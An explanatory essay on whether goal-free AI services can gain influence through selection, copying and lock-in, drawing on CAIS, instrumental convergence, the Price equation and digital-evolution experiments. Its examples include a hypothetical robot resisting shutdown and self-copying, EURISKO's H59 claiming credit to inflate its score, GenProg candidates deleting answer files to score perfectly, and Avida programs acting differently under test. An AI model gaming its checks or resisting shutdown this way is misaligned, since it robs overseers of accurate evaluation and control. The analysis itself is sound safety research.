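# Can AI services without goals accumulate power? Selection, copying and lock-in among AI services

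## What are AI services, and what would it mean for them to gain power without wanting it?

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition comes from *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Machine translation, speech recognition and web search are familiar examples, since each job ends when the system returns the requested result. The page contrasts services with agentic AGI, a general artificial intelligence that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

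The term belongs to a larger proposal in K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that AI could surpass human ability in every area without anyone building a single artificial mind. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general capability comes from a large collection of services, some of which develop further services. Agents are one of the many products this collection can supply, and they are optional. Drexler was arguing against a literature that pictured advanced AI as one rational agent with a plan for the world. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits him with guessing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as many interacting services. His later synthesis, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the core claim that intelligence is a resource people can steer without autonomous agents that have their own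 agendas.

If Drexler is right, there is much less reason for the well-known worry that AI will try to grab power, because a system with no agenda has no reason to do so. Whether power could build up around such systems anyway is a separate question.

### Translation as the model case

Drexler's standard example of a service is a translator, which takes text in one language and returns it in another. In programming terms, it is a function from strings to strings. Each request is a separate episode, so the translator carries no unfinished work from one request to the next.

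A system that only translates could still draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering to translate better, and Drexler sees no obstacle to it surpassing every human expert in those fields. The running copy doesn't have to learn anything, because developers can gather data from many copies, train a new version centrally, test it and release it. Unlike an animal, which has to stay alive to do anything, the translator can start on demand and shut down when it finishes translating.

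Agents differ from AI services. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. The line between services and agents is blurry in practice. Tarsney notes that large language models aren't particularly agentic on their own, but developers can embed one in a "language agent", in which the user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and adjusts to feedback.

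A system that plans and acts can still be a service that delivers a bounded result, such as software that books one train journey within a spending limit and then stops. The important property is whether the system represents any aim beyond its task. We call a system goal-free if it represents none, and so has no plan to survive, spread or gain resources. A goal-free translation system may well have an objective in the loose sense that its developers scored it on quality, but that objective doesn't extend beyond the sentence it is translating.

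### Why long-range goals make power useful

The worry about agents goes back to Steve Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". The example that contrasts best with the translator is in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a lecture he gave the year after that paper. It describes a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone unplugs it, so it will act to prevent that. Extra hardware helps it play, so it will try to take resources and copy itself onto other machines. Both behaviours follow from the chess goal and competent planning, even though nobody gave the robot a fear of death or a desire to steal.

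Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims he proposes are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

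Tarsney's decision-theoretic version shows where the pull comes from. Picture an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow yields a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over those outcomes. Write L(t) for the set of lotteries open to the agent at position t, and u(l) for the expected utility of lottery l. The position is then worth

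u(t) = max u(l), over all l in L(t).

If position A offers every lottery that position B offers, plus a few more, then A is worth at least as much as B whatever the agent's final goals are, because adding lotteries can't lower the value of the best one. An observer who knows nothing about those goals can therefore predict that the agent will prefer A or be indifferent. Being switched off usually reduces an agent's options, and money and hardware usually increase them.

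Often, though, neither set contains the other. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks every pair of options, and he concludes that the thesis has "an element of truth" but perhaps limited predictive use. It is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step, arguing that even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

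Thorstad is right that even if power is useful to an agent, it takes a separate argument to show that the agent would pursue it no matter what. But even on his reading, an agent with long-term goals often has some reason to seek power, and an AI translator is supposed to have no such reason.

### How a bounded task escapes, and what the escape depends on

Drexler accepts instrumental convergence but argues that it applies to a narrower range of systems. Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to preserve itself assumes that the AI has a goal extending some way into the future. Drexler observes that Google's neural translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received, and that this holds at any level of intelligence. In Tarsney's notation, if utility depends only on the translated sentence, then two positions that allow the same translation are equally valuable, even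 if one would give the system more money or running time afterwards.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports Drexler here. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which implies that a highly intelligent machine might have a goal that expires in two seconds. People usually cite the thesis to warn that such a machine might have a terrible goal.

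A short deadline isn't enough by itself, however. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Bostrom gives a sharper case in a footnote. An agent told to make 32 paperclips makes them, then spends extra resources checking that there really are 32, then checks again. If, for illustration, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000 after the first count and each recount cuts it tenfold, the first recount is worth 0.0009 of the goal's full value, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if the agent has no penalty for using resources, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring the means to check. With a penalty of 0.0001 per recount, it stops after one recount.

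The limit on resources therefore matters as much as the limit on time, which is a good reason to include both in the definition of a service. Drexler's example of a translator includes a penalty for using resources, because its developers optimise it for efficiency as well as quality. That pressure removes computation spent on anything except translating.

Developers don't have to build systems this way. Drexler imagines a reinforcement-learning system (one trained by trial, error and reward) with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. He notes that crashing a power grid could raise the value of a bet against the market. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review another argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Systems that competently pursue goals are good at complex tasks, so developers may build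 them deliberately, or goal pursuit may emerge unintentionally in training. How many real products stay goal-free is therefore an open empirical question, but we can still assume the case that favours Drexler, in which all of them do.

### The question that remains

Instrumental convergence and the argument that AI services escape it are both about whether a single system has a reason to seek power, so we can't infer from either which systems will multiply.

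Imagine two translators, equally goal-free. One produces slightly smoother sentences. More people install it, its maker earns more and rents more computers, and phone manufacturers start to build it in. Some years later it runs on a billion devices and its rival has disappeared. Neither program contained a plan to spread. The population of translators changed because people kept and copied one variant more than the other, and a change of that kind is called selection. (Drexler knew that a whole system can drift in directions that none of its parts plans. His word for such tendencies is "tropisms".)

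On some definitions of power, the successful translator can't have gained any. In the formal model that Thorstad examines, power is an agent's ability to reach states it values. A goal-free service values no states, so its power is zero by definition, however many devices it runs on. A more useful measure is influence, the degree to which outcomes depend on what a system does, whether or not it aims at them. We can test for it by asking how much else would change if the system behaved differently.

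A system can gain influence in at least three ways. It can seek influence, as the chess robot does. It can spread because people copy it more than its rivals, so that the same behaviour appears in more places. Or people can come to depend on it, arranging their work so that each thing it does has a larger effect.

Copying and dependence often go together, but a service can have one without the other. An app that ships on every phone but that nobody opens has almost no influence, while a program that schedules a city's ambulances has a lot, even if only one copy exists. Dependence can also harden into lock-in, where switching to a better service is harder than staying with the current one.

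Bales and colleagues give a similar list of reasons why AI systems might acquire power: superior capability, easy copying in huge numbers, and people voluntarily handing over control because the systems are useful. They are writing about power-seeking systems, and in their argument from numbers they assume that the copies cooperate. Influence, as used here, doesn't require cooperation. For example, if every copy of a translator renders a legal term in the same slightly wrong way, the error appears in every contract they translate that uses the term.

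### Four cases

A thermostat has no goals, but it has influence from the day someone installs it, because the temperature of the room depends on it. It doesn't seek or gain more influence, and ten years later it still controls the same room. If builders then install the same model in every flat in the city, the design gains influence even though each thermostat works as it always did.

Wheat is an example of something that gained power without seeking it. Some ten thousand years ago it was a wild grass in the Near East. People gathered the grain that stayed on the ear and sowed some of it, so plants with that trait came to fill their fields. Farmers now grow wheat on every continent except Antarctica. It has shaped what people eat, when they work and where they settled, and failed harvests have brought down governments. Wheat has no aims, and its influence grew as a by-product of farmers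 wanting bread. It also gained this influence while remaining under human control. People still decide what to sow, although a society that lives on bread can't easily stop growing wheat.

A growth-obsessed company does seek power. Its executives plan to enter new markets and buy up competitors, and they pursue size partly for its own sake. Plenty of such companies still go bankrupt. When one succeeds, it usually does so by the other two routes as well, opening more branches and making itself hard for customers to do without. Seeking power adds flexibility, because if a regulator blocks a merger, the executives can look for another way to the same end. Wheat can't do this, so it doesn't grow where the soil is unsuitable and nobody helps.

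If a popular translation app is goal-free, it resembles wheat more than it resembles the company, because it represents no aim beyond the current sentence and so doesn't seek influence. It gains influence first through copying, as people recommend it and manufacturers install it, and then through dependence, as clinics stop hiring interpreters and small exporters negotiate through it. Its phrasing begins to affect what patients understand and what buyers agree to. The firm that sells the app may want to grow as much as any other firm, and this can speed up the process, but it isn't necessary. Volunteers with no wish to grow could give away the same program, and if it translated well enough, the clinics would still let their interpreters go.

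## How can selection build up influence that nothing seeks?

Wheat spread without having aims. Evolutionary biologists have worked out fairly precisely what spreading requires, and their theory applies to anything that people or nature copy, including software.

### The conditions for selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
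2. Differences in success: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three conditions hold. For AI services, deployment success (how much use, money, computing power and copying a service receives) takes the place of survival and reproduction. Heredity is the resemblance between a service and the later versions developers derive from it. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, makes the empirical claim that AI development is likely to meet all three conditions.

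The conditions don't require genes or scarce resources, though people associate both with evolution. Traits can equally be inherited through culture. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though neither takes anything from the other. So selection can operate in a young market with room for everybody.

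Selection can act on things that are not alive and have no goals, such as RNA molecules. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a molecule of RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies RNA and a supply of chemical building blocks. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which replicated faster than the original. When the researchers added a substance that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a resistant molecule has about 1,400 times as many descendants as an original one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage.

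The third condition needs a small correction. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that offspring must inherit the trait that went with success, but not the success itself. If tall people have more children in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation is taller even if height no longer helps anyone have children. Similarly, a translator that spread because of its smooth phrasing meets the corrected condition if its next version phrases things the same way.

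### From a 1% share to half the market

The replicator equation describes how shares change when variants grow at different rates. Let x be a service's share of all use this month, w its growth factor (1.5 means 50% growth), and W the average growth factor of all services, weighted by their shares. Next month's share is

x′ = x · w / W.

A service gains share whenever it grows faster than average. How fast it grows in absolute terms doesn't matter.

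Suppose a new translation service has 1,000 users and its rivals have 99,000 between them. The new service grows 50% a month and the rivals grow 20%. The average growth factor in the first month is 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.203, so the new service's share rises from 1% to 0.01 × 1.5 / 1.203, or about 1.25%.

For later months, it is quicker to track the ratio of the newcomer's users to everyone else's, which starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 each month. The newcomer reaches half the market after t months, where 1.25^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.25, or about 20.6. After 21 months it has roughly 4.99 million users and its rivals have 4.55 million. If the growth rates hold for another 21 months, it has 99% of the market.

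The newcomer's share is still under 4% after six months and about 13% after a year, so someone who looked at the market then might reasonably ignore it. The rivals never shrink, and their combined use grows 46-fold over the 21 months, so a firm that watched only its own user numbers would think it was doing very well. Although no service in the example has a goal, the newcomer's phrasing habits go from affecting one translation in a hundred to affecting about half of them, assuming that all users translate about the same amount.

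Constant growth rates are a strong assumption. A service that becomes more useful as more people adopt it will grow faster as it spreads, and one that has already reached its natural customers will grow more slowly. The equation still works, but someone has to supply a new value of w each month, and the equation can't be used to find it.

### What selection does to a trait

Shares show which service is winning. To see whether a market is drifting towards services with more influence, we need to track influence across the whole population of services. We can do this with an equation that George Price developed in evolutionary theory.

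Price wanted a concept of selection that covered crystals, words, firms and products as well as animals. He therefore defined selection without mentioning preferences or decisions in *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), which he wrote around 1971 and which was published after his death. Under his definition, selection occurs whenever the amounts of different things change in a way that is non-randomly related to some property they have. A chooser may be present, as when a cook picks apples, but isn't required.

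The equation says that

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is the trait and w is relative growth, a service's growth factor divided by the average. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between relative growth and the trait, which is positive when services with more of the trait grow faster. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average across services of Δz, the change in the trait from one version of a service to the next, weighted by relative growth.

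We can score each of three equally common services on how hard it is to leave, from 0 (a customer can switch in a minute) to 1 (a customer can't switch at all).

| Service | Difficulty of leaving | Growth factor | Relative growth | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.909 | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.091 | 33.3% | 36.4% |

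The average score starts at 0.500. The covariance is the mean, across services, of each service's distance from the average score multiplied by its distance from average relative growth: (0.3 × 0.091 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.091) / 3, or about 0.018. No service became harder or easier to leave, so the transmission term is zero. The average score still rises to 0.518, which means the typical user is now slightly more locked in.

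Now suppose developers lower every score by 0.02 when they update. The transmission term becomes −0.02, which slightly more than cancels the rise of 0.018 and leaves the average at 0.498.

A cut exactly equal to the selection term would have left the average at 0.500, although the services' shares would still have shifted. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the proportions don't shift either. Wealthier individuals leave more offspring and wealth runs in families, but children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. In Brandon's example the two tendencies cancel exactly, and the population looks the same in every generation. Lewontin's three conditions therefore don't guarantee change.

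Some critics think the Price equation is empty. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity, true by definition, and doesn't predict anything. He replies that a child learning football does need to know that goals are what count, and that the equation similarly supplies a general definition of selection. Both sides seem right to me about different uses of the equation. We can use it to work out what to measure and where somebody could intervene, but not to determine whether hard-to-leave AI services grow faster.

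### Who can offset selection

Customers' choices determine each of the three services' share of use, but developers decide what each service is like, so they can counteract a rise in the average score. How much they counteract it depends on which developers act. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that a parent with few offspring contributes little to the transmission term. If only the maker of service C acted, cutting its score by 0.05 would cancel the whole rise. If only the maker of service A acted, it would need to cut its score by 0.06 at each update, and because that score starts at only 0.2, it would reach zero within four updates.

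The firm best placed to offset selection is therefore the one that has gained most from it. If difficulty of leaving causes the growth, C's cut of 0.05 lowers its growth by about 1.7 percentage points per round, a real sacrifice for a firm acting alone. When all three firms make the same cut, their relative positions barely change, which is a reason to expect more from a common rule than from one firm's promise.

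People outside the firms can change the selection term. Price showed that this term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of growth against the trait, which here is 0.06 × 0.303. Customers make the slope flatter when they ask, before signing up, how they would get their data out. If enough of them refuse services that are hard to leave, the slope turns negative and selection lowers the average. A regulator that requires every service to export data in a common format reduces the variance, because the services then differ less. If the scores had been 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with the same slope, selection would have added 0.032, and the developers' cut of 0.02 would not have offset it.

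Following the biologist George Williams, Frank argues that selection can shape inherited information only if it works faster than copying degrades it, and he stresses that the balance often depends on timescale. If developers update every month but customers reconsider their choice once a year, twelve cuts of 0.02 come between rounds of selection, which is far more than selection can make up. But developers can correct only for a trait they are watching. If nobody measures difficulty of leaving, there is no reason to expect the transmission term to be negative, and it could easily be positive.

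### Traits that come along with the ones people choose

Customers may choose a service that is hard to leave because that trait occurs together with something they want. Price gives an example of this kind of selection. A prospector picks up pieces of rock that glitter with gold. In this mineral, gold occurs together with silver, which is hard to recognise by eye. The prospector therefore goes home with a bag that is unusually rich in silver, despite selecting only for gold.

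Influence could accumulate through customers' choices even if no service seeks it. A legal-drafting service that remembers a client's past contracts produces better drafts, so customers choose it. The memory also makes the service harder to leave, because a competitor would have to start without it. As customers sensibly choose services for their quality, the average service becomes harder to leave.

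A positive covariance isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. Godfrey-Smith holds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction. Otherwise the trait is a hitchhiker, carried along by another trait that did help to cause them. A developer can remove a hitchhiking trait without losing customers. If difficulty of leaving is a hitchhiker, for instance, the developer can safely add an export button that lets people take their contracts elsewhere, but if customers stay because leaving is difficult, the developer will lose business. The case is harder when the same feature both improves quality and makes leaving difficult, as memory partly does.

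### Chance

Variants also spread by luck, which biologists call drift. Price argued that "random selection" isn't selection. He noted that a shopper who had paid for "Selected Eggs" would agree if they learned that someone had picked the eggs at random.

A simple model shows that one variant can take over a population by luck alone. The population stays at a fixed size, and at each step one randomly chosen member is copied and one is removed. If no variant has an advantage, each variant's probability of eventually taking over the population equals its present share. A service with 1% of the market would then have a 1% chance of ending up with all of it, even though its design was no better than its rivals'.

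A better variant can also die out by chance. A variant with a 25% advantage, the same ratio as the fast-growing translator had, takes over only about one time in five when it starts as a single copy in a large population. Otherwise it dies out early. Starting from ten copies, it takes over about 89% of the time. The smooth curve of the replicator equation therefore describes services that already have a fair number of users.

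A variant is less exposed to luck when more independent choices affect whether it spreads, and there can be far fewer of these choices than users. If three phone manufacturers decide which translator comes installed on a billion phones, the outcome depends on three decisions, and one executive's whim could determine it.

Drift is hard to tell from selection afterwards. Gardner describes using expected growth in the Price equation instead of actual growth, to remove the effect of chance. Godfrey-Smith objects that an accident can produce exactly the expected result, so a match with expectation doesn't show what caused it. He prefers to ask whether the trait made a difference. For a translator, that would mean asking whether it would still have spread if its phrasing had been worse. A service that wins by luck has just as much influence as one that wins on merit. But luck doesn't tend to favour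 the same trait repeatedly, so it's a poor explanation for a trait that keeps increasing across many separate markets.

### Sorting and cumulative selection

So far, selection has only sorted the three services in the table, changing how common each one is. If they keep their growth factors and nobody modifies them, the average difficulty of leaving rises to 0.66 after ten rounds and 0.74 after twenty. It can never pass 0.8, the score of the service that is hardest to leave, because sorting doesn't create new variants.

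Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, draw this line for firms and other institutions. They use the term "subset selection" for a round of elimination, such as a wave of bankruptcies or a wolverine killing the slowest reindeer in a herd. Each round removes variation, so repeated rounds eventually come to a halt unless something else replenishes it. In what they call "generative selection", successful variants get copied imperfectly, the imperfect copies are new variants, and the process can continue indefinitely. (Vrba and Gould, whom they cite, use "sorting" more narrowly, for differences in survival that someone has observed without yet identifying the cause.)

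Copying with variation allows selection to become cumulative, meaning that each round starts from what the last round kept. This makes selection much more powerful. Suppose a feature needs ten separate changes, and each change turns up in one new variant out of a hundred. Getting all ten at once would take about 100 to the power of 10 attempts, a 1 followed by twenty zeros. If people keep and copy each change as it appears, it takes about a hundred attempts per change, or a thousand in total.

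However, each of the ten changes has to help, or at least do no harm, when it occurs. A designer or an agent with a plan can keep a useless part because it will be useful later, but selection can't.

Cumulative selection could produce hard-to-remove services that sorting can't. For example, one version of a note-taking service might save its users' preferences, and people like it. Developers build on that version, and a variant that also reads the calendar does better. A later variant fills in forms by default, and a still later one communicates with other companies' software on the user's behalf. Customers chose each addition because it was convenient. The resulting service would be very difficult to remove from its users' working lives, although nobody at any stage set out to make it so.

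The result of selection doesn't have to be good for anybody. Hodgson and Knudsen emphasise that neither kind of selection implies improvement, since a dictator who shuts down the most efficient firms is also selecting among firms. They add that powerful groups of entities can sometimes change the rules of selection. They are writing about firms and other institutions, whose people can notice the rules and lobby to change them.

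### Speaking as if there were an aim

The products of cumulative selection often look as if they had a purpose, and biologists often talk about them that way. They might say that a rat kills a malformed pup because it "knows" the pup won't survive and "doesn't want" to waste milk on it. They mean that rats which behaved like this left more surviving offspring, not that the rat reasoned it out.

Richard Dawkins made the most famous use of this language when he called genes selfish. A gene is selfish in his sense if its effects have tended to produce more copies of it, even though it has no wishes. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Dawkins distinguished replicators, which make copies of themselves, from vehicles, the larger things that carry them and that selection acts on directly. The philosopher David Hull proposed the term "interactor"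 for anything that interacts as a whole with its environment. For an AI service, the closest thing to a replicator is the code, the trained model and the design, while the interactor is the running service that a clinic or law firm uses. The comparison is loose because code needs developers to copy it.

The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this habit agential thinking. His book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) describes two attitudes to it. Some see it as anthropomorphism, a result of the human tendency to see intentions where there are none, while others see it as a natural and justifiable way to reason about what evolution produces. It helps to distinguish personifying evolved organisms from personifying evolution itself. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, remarks that popular culture turns evolution into a "mother nature" who chooses the best traits and discards the worst.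 Talk of what "the market wants" from AI services likewise personifies the selection process rather than the services.

Some biologists hold that organisms are literally agents, in a way that neither their mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) argue in *Biological agency* that this idea is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. Their criticism applies only to the literal claim, so the rat shorthand is still acceptable as long as everyone remembers that it is shorthand.

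This is easier to forget with AI services, because some software does have represented goals and the same sentence could be literally true. "This assistant is trying to make itself indispensable" might mean that the system has a plan to do so, or that people kept the versions they found hardest to do without. When circumstances change, a system with a plan can look for another route, as the growth-obsessed company could, but a system without goals can't. Hodgson and Knudsen use the example of moth populations that become darker where pollution has blackened the trees, and lighter again once the air clears. No moth looks for a new disguise, although the change makes them appear to be trying to hide. Birds eat the dark moths on pale trunks, and the population becomes lighter only because paler moths leave more offspring.

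## Has software without goals ever evolved to serve itself?

Software without goals has evolved to serve itself in several experiments since the early 1980s. Most of the programs are so short that anyone can read them in full and check that they contain no representation of a goal. A hidden plan therefore can't explain why one of them spreads to the detriment of other programs or of what its maker wanted.

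### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He wrote an 80-instruction program that measured its own length, reserved a block of memory that size and copied itself into it. He then placed one copy in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions.

Tierra gave each program small slices of processor time in turn. Once the memory was about 80% full, Tierra began deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that had made many errors. It also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents. Ray set no task or target, but programs that reproduced quickly and made few errors became common.

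The parasites arose from the way programs in Tierra find their own code. Each part of a program carries a short label, and the program finds a part by searching nearby memory for that label. In Ray's original program, one flipped bit can turn the label of the copying routine into the label that marks the program's end. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring have no copying routine.

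Such an offspring can't reproduce alone. But Tierra stopped programs only from overwriting each other's memory, so any program could run its neighbour's code. When the 45-instruction program searches for a copying routine, it finds one in a neighbouring program and runs it. It has less to copy than its neighbour, so it reproduces faster. Ray called these programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour to run on his laptop.

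Parasites depended on their hosts, so when hosts became scarce the parasites died off and the hosts recovered. Later, 79-instruction programs appeared that parasites couldn't exploit, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could. In some runs "hyper-parasites" evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine reset the parasite's processor to the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct.

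Ray designed the first of these programs, and the rest evolved. The parasites in Tierra harmed other programs, but they didn't frustrate Ray's wishes, because he was hoping for variety. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own accounts, reports that he had expected perhaps years of tinkering before anything interesting happened.

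Ray also kept a good deal of control over whether programs evolved to be smaller or larger, though he didn't foresee how they would do so. He studied the parasites' ecology in detail only in runs where the rule for sharing processor time favoured small programs, so losing code was an advantage. When he changed the rule to favour large ones, programs usually grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions.

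### A rule that took credit for others' discoveries

EURISKO, a program from a few years earlier, did work against its maker's purpose. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it to make discoveries in fields from mathematics to chip design. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it", and it could write new heuristics and modify old ones. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. Other things being equal, EURISKO gave priority to heuristics with higher Worth.

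The program also recorded the creator of each idea. According to George Johnson, who reported on EURISKO, these entries at first always named Lenat, but over time more and more of them named a heuristic instead.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, recalls that the researchers were excited but at first couldn't see what made it so good. Watching it closely, they found that whenever EURISKO made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to fix because any rule could change any part of the program, including safeguards the researchers added. They eventually protected a small core of code that no rule could change.

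The scoring system selected H59 because of an instruction that wrote a name in a particular place, and this required no desire for recognition. H59 gained priority over other rules but, unlike Tierra's parasites, did not produce offspring. The system was therefore sorting existing variants, not building up a long series of improvements.

Lenat describes a second odd heuristic, which was to delete all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible. It happened to be one of the first heuristics that EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem. Neither rule helped to make discoveries, but H59 lasted longer because it improved its own score instead of causing its own deletion.

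Lenat reviewed EURISKO's results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. These reviews made H59 easy to find because its score was near the top of the scale, but he was also hoping to see high scores.

### When people write the scoring rule

Engineers who evolve software usually write a formula to score programs, and the computer copies the ones that score highest, much as a breeder selects animals. Programs can still spread for reasons the engineers didn't intend.

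Lehman and colleagues describe an example from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a candidate's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that candidate and its peers.

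The collection also includes a case from Avida, a system in which self-copying programs get extra processor time for doing calculations. The programs evolved to behave differently during tests than at other times.

In both of these cases the researchers could blame a flaw in their measurement, but that explanation doesn't work as well for "bloat", a problem in early attempts to evolve computer programs. The programs kept growing until they took so long to run that the experiments became extremely slow. Researchers could delete most of the added code without changing what the programs did.

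The cause was the copying process. Random changes to a program usually make it worse, but a change to useless code does no harm. Suppose a program has 50 working instructions and one random instruction changes in each copy. Without useless code, the change always hits a working instruction. Adding 450 useless instructions reduces that chance to one in ten. The longer program scores no better than the short one, but more of its offspring work, so its descendants become common. The exercise was meant to improve the programs, but the useless code also blocked changes that could have done so.

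Bloat therefore spread without raising any program's score. In the same way, a trait that makes an AI service more likely to survive an update unchanged could spread even if the company measures the quality of its services accurately. For example, engineers may leave a component alone because many others rely on it, even if a better one is available.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote his first self-copying program by hand. Google researchers later tested whether such programs would appear without anyone writing one. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a memory with 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long. They treated the strings as programs in a tiny language with ten instructions, two of which copy a byte from one place to another.

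In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program, and then separated the two halves. There was no scoring formula, and code could spread only by overwriting other code. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds.

Even when the researchers added a working self-copier that they had written by hand, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Another program could overwrite it before it had made many copies. A new service with few users can also fail because of early bad luck.

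Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Self-copiers took over in only 3 of 1,000 short runs, so few can have been present from the start. Takeovers were also about as common without random mutation as with it.

Members of the same team have since revised part of this account. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that can identify a self-copier before it spreads. When programs ran in pairs, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million tests on average. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million tests, but drawing strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000, about a tenth as many as letting programs interact. This fits an older finding by the computer scientist John Koza, mentioned in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025),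 that random search could turn up self-copying programs in the language Lisp.

Takeovers still required interaction, because a self-copier can't spread without writing over other programs. Knierim and colleagues could block takeovers by cancelling interactions that built up longer stretches of copied code, but self-copiers continued to appear. An accident can thus produce a self-copier, but whether it spreads depends on the routes by which programs get copied. People who run such a system may find it easier to control those routes than to prevent every accident.

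### What carries over to AI services

Copying took few resources in all of these experiments, and most also had short generations, much variation and little supervision. Commercial AI services share some of these features.

Copying an AI service is also cheap compared with building one, because a company can put a trained model on a thousand more servers without training it again. But running each copy costs money, and the service doesn't do the copying. A translator spreads when a developer, a phone manufacturer or a customer decides to use it, so there is no direct equivalent of a parasite that runs its neighbour's copying routine. EURISKO is a closer comparison, because H59 rose through a score that determined what the system used next. App-store rankings and customer ratings similarly influence which services people use.

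AI services go through generations much more slowly than Tierra's programs did. A full memory in Tierra held about 375 programs, and each needed roughly 800 instructions to reproduce, so a generation took about a minute and a half on Ray's laptop and a thousand generations took about a day. A service with one new version a month would take 83 years to go through a thousand generations. Developers can change a service's instructions or settings more often than its underlying model, which reduces the difference, but services are still slower.

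Variation complicates the comparison. Ray designed a special machine language for Tierra because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change breaks it. Lenat had the same problem with large programs and got useful variants only after he divided his rules into small parts with known functions. Conventional software would therefore probably not evolve as Tierra's programs did.

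Engineers design new versions of AI services and training adjusts them, so a much larger share of the variants work than in Tierra, where variation came from random damage. There are far fewer variants, but each can differ from the last in a useful way. Engineers can also reject a change that they expect to cause trouble later, which nothing in Tierra could do.

Supervision is the most important difference. Ray let his programs run, whereas companies test their services before release, customers complain about them and regulators can investigate. Lehman and colleagues conclude from their collection that anyone who applies digital evolution to real-world systems needs to supervise it carefully and look for ways a program could exploit the set-up. In the GenProg experiments, for instance, the researchers eventually stopped the cheating by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

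But more supervision helps only if the supervisors want to remove what they find. Lenat gained nothing by keeping H59 once he understood it, but a company that profits when its service is hard to leave has a financial reason to keep it that way.

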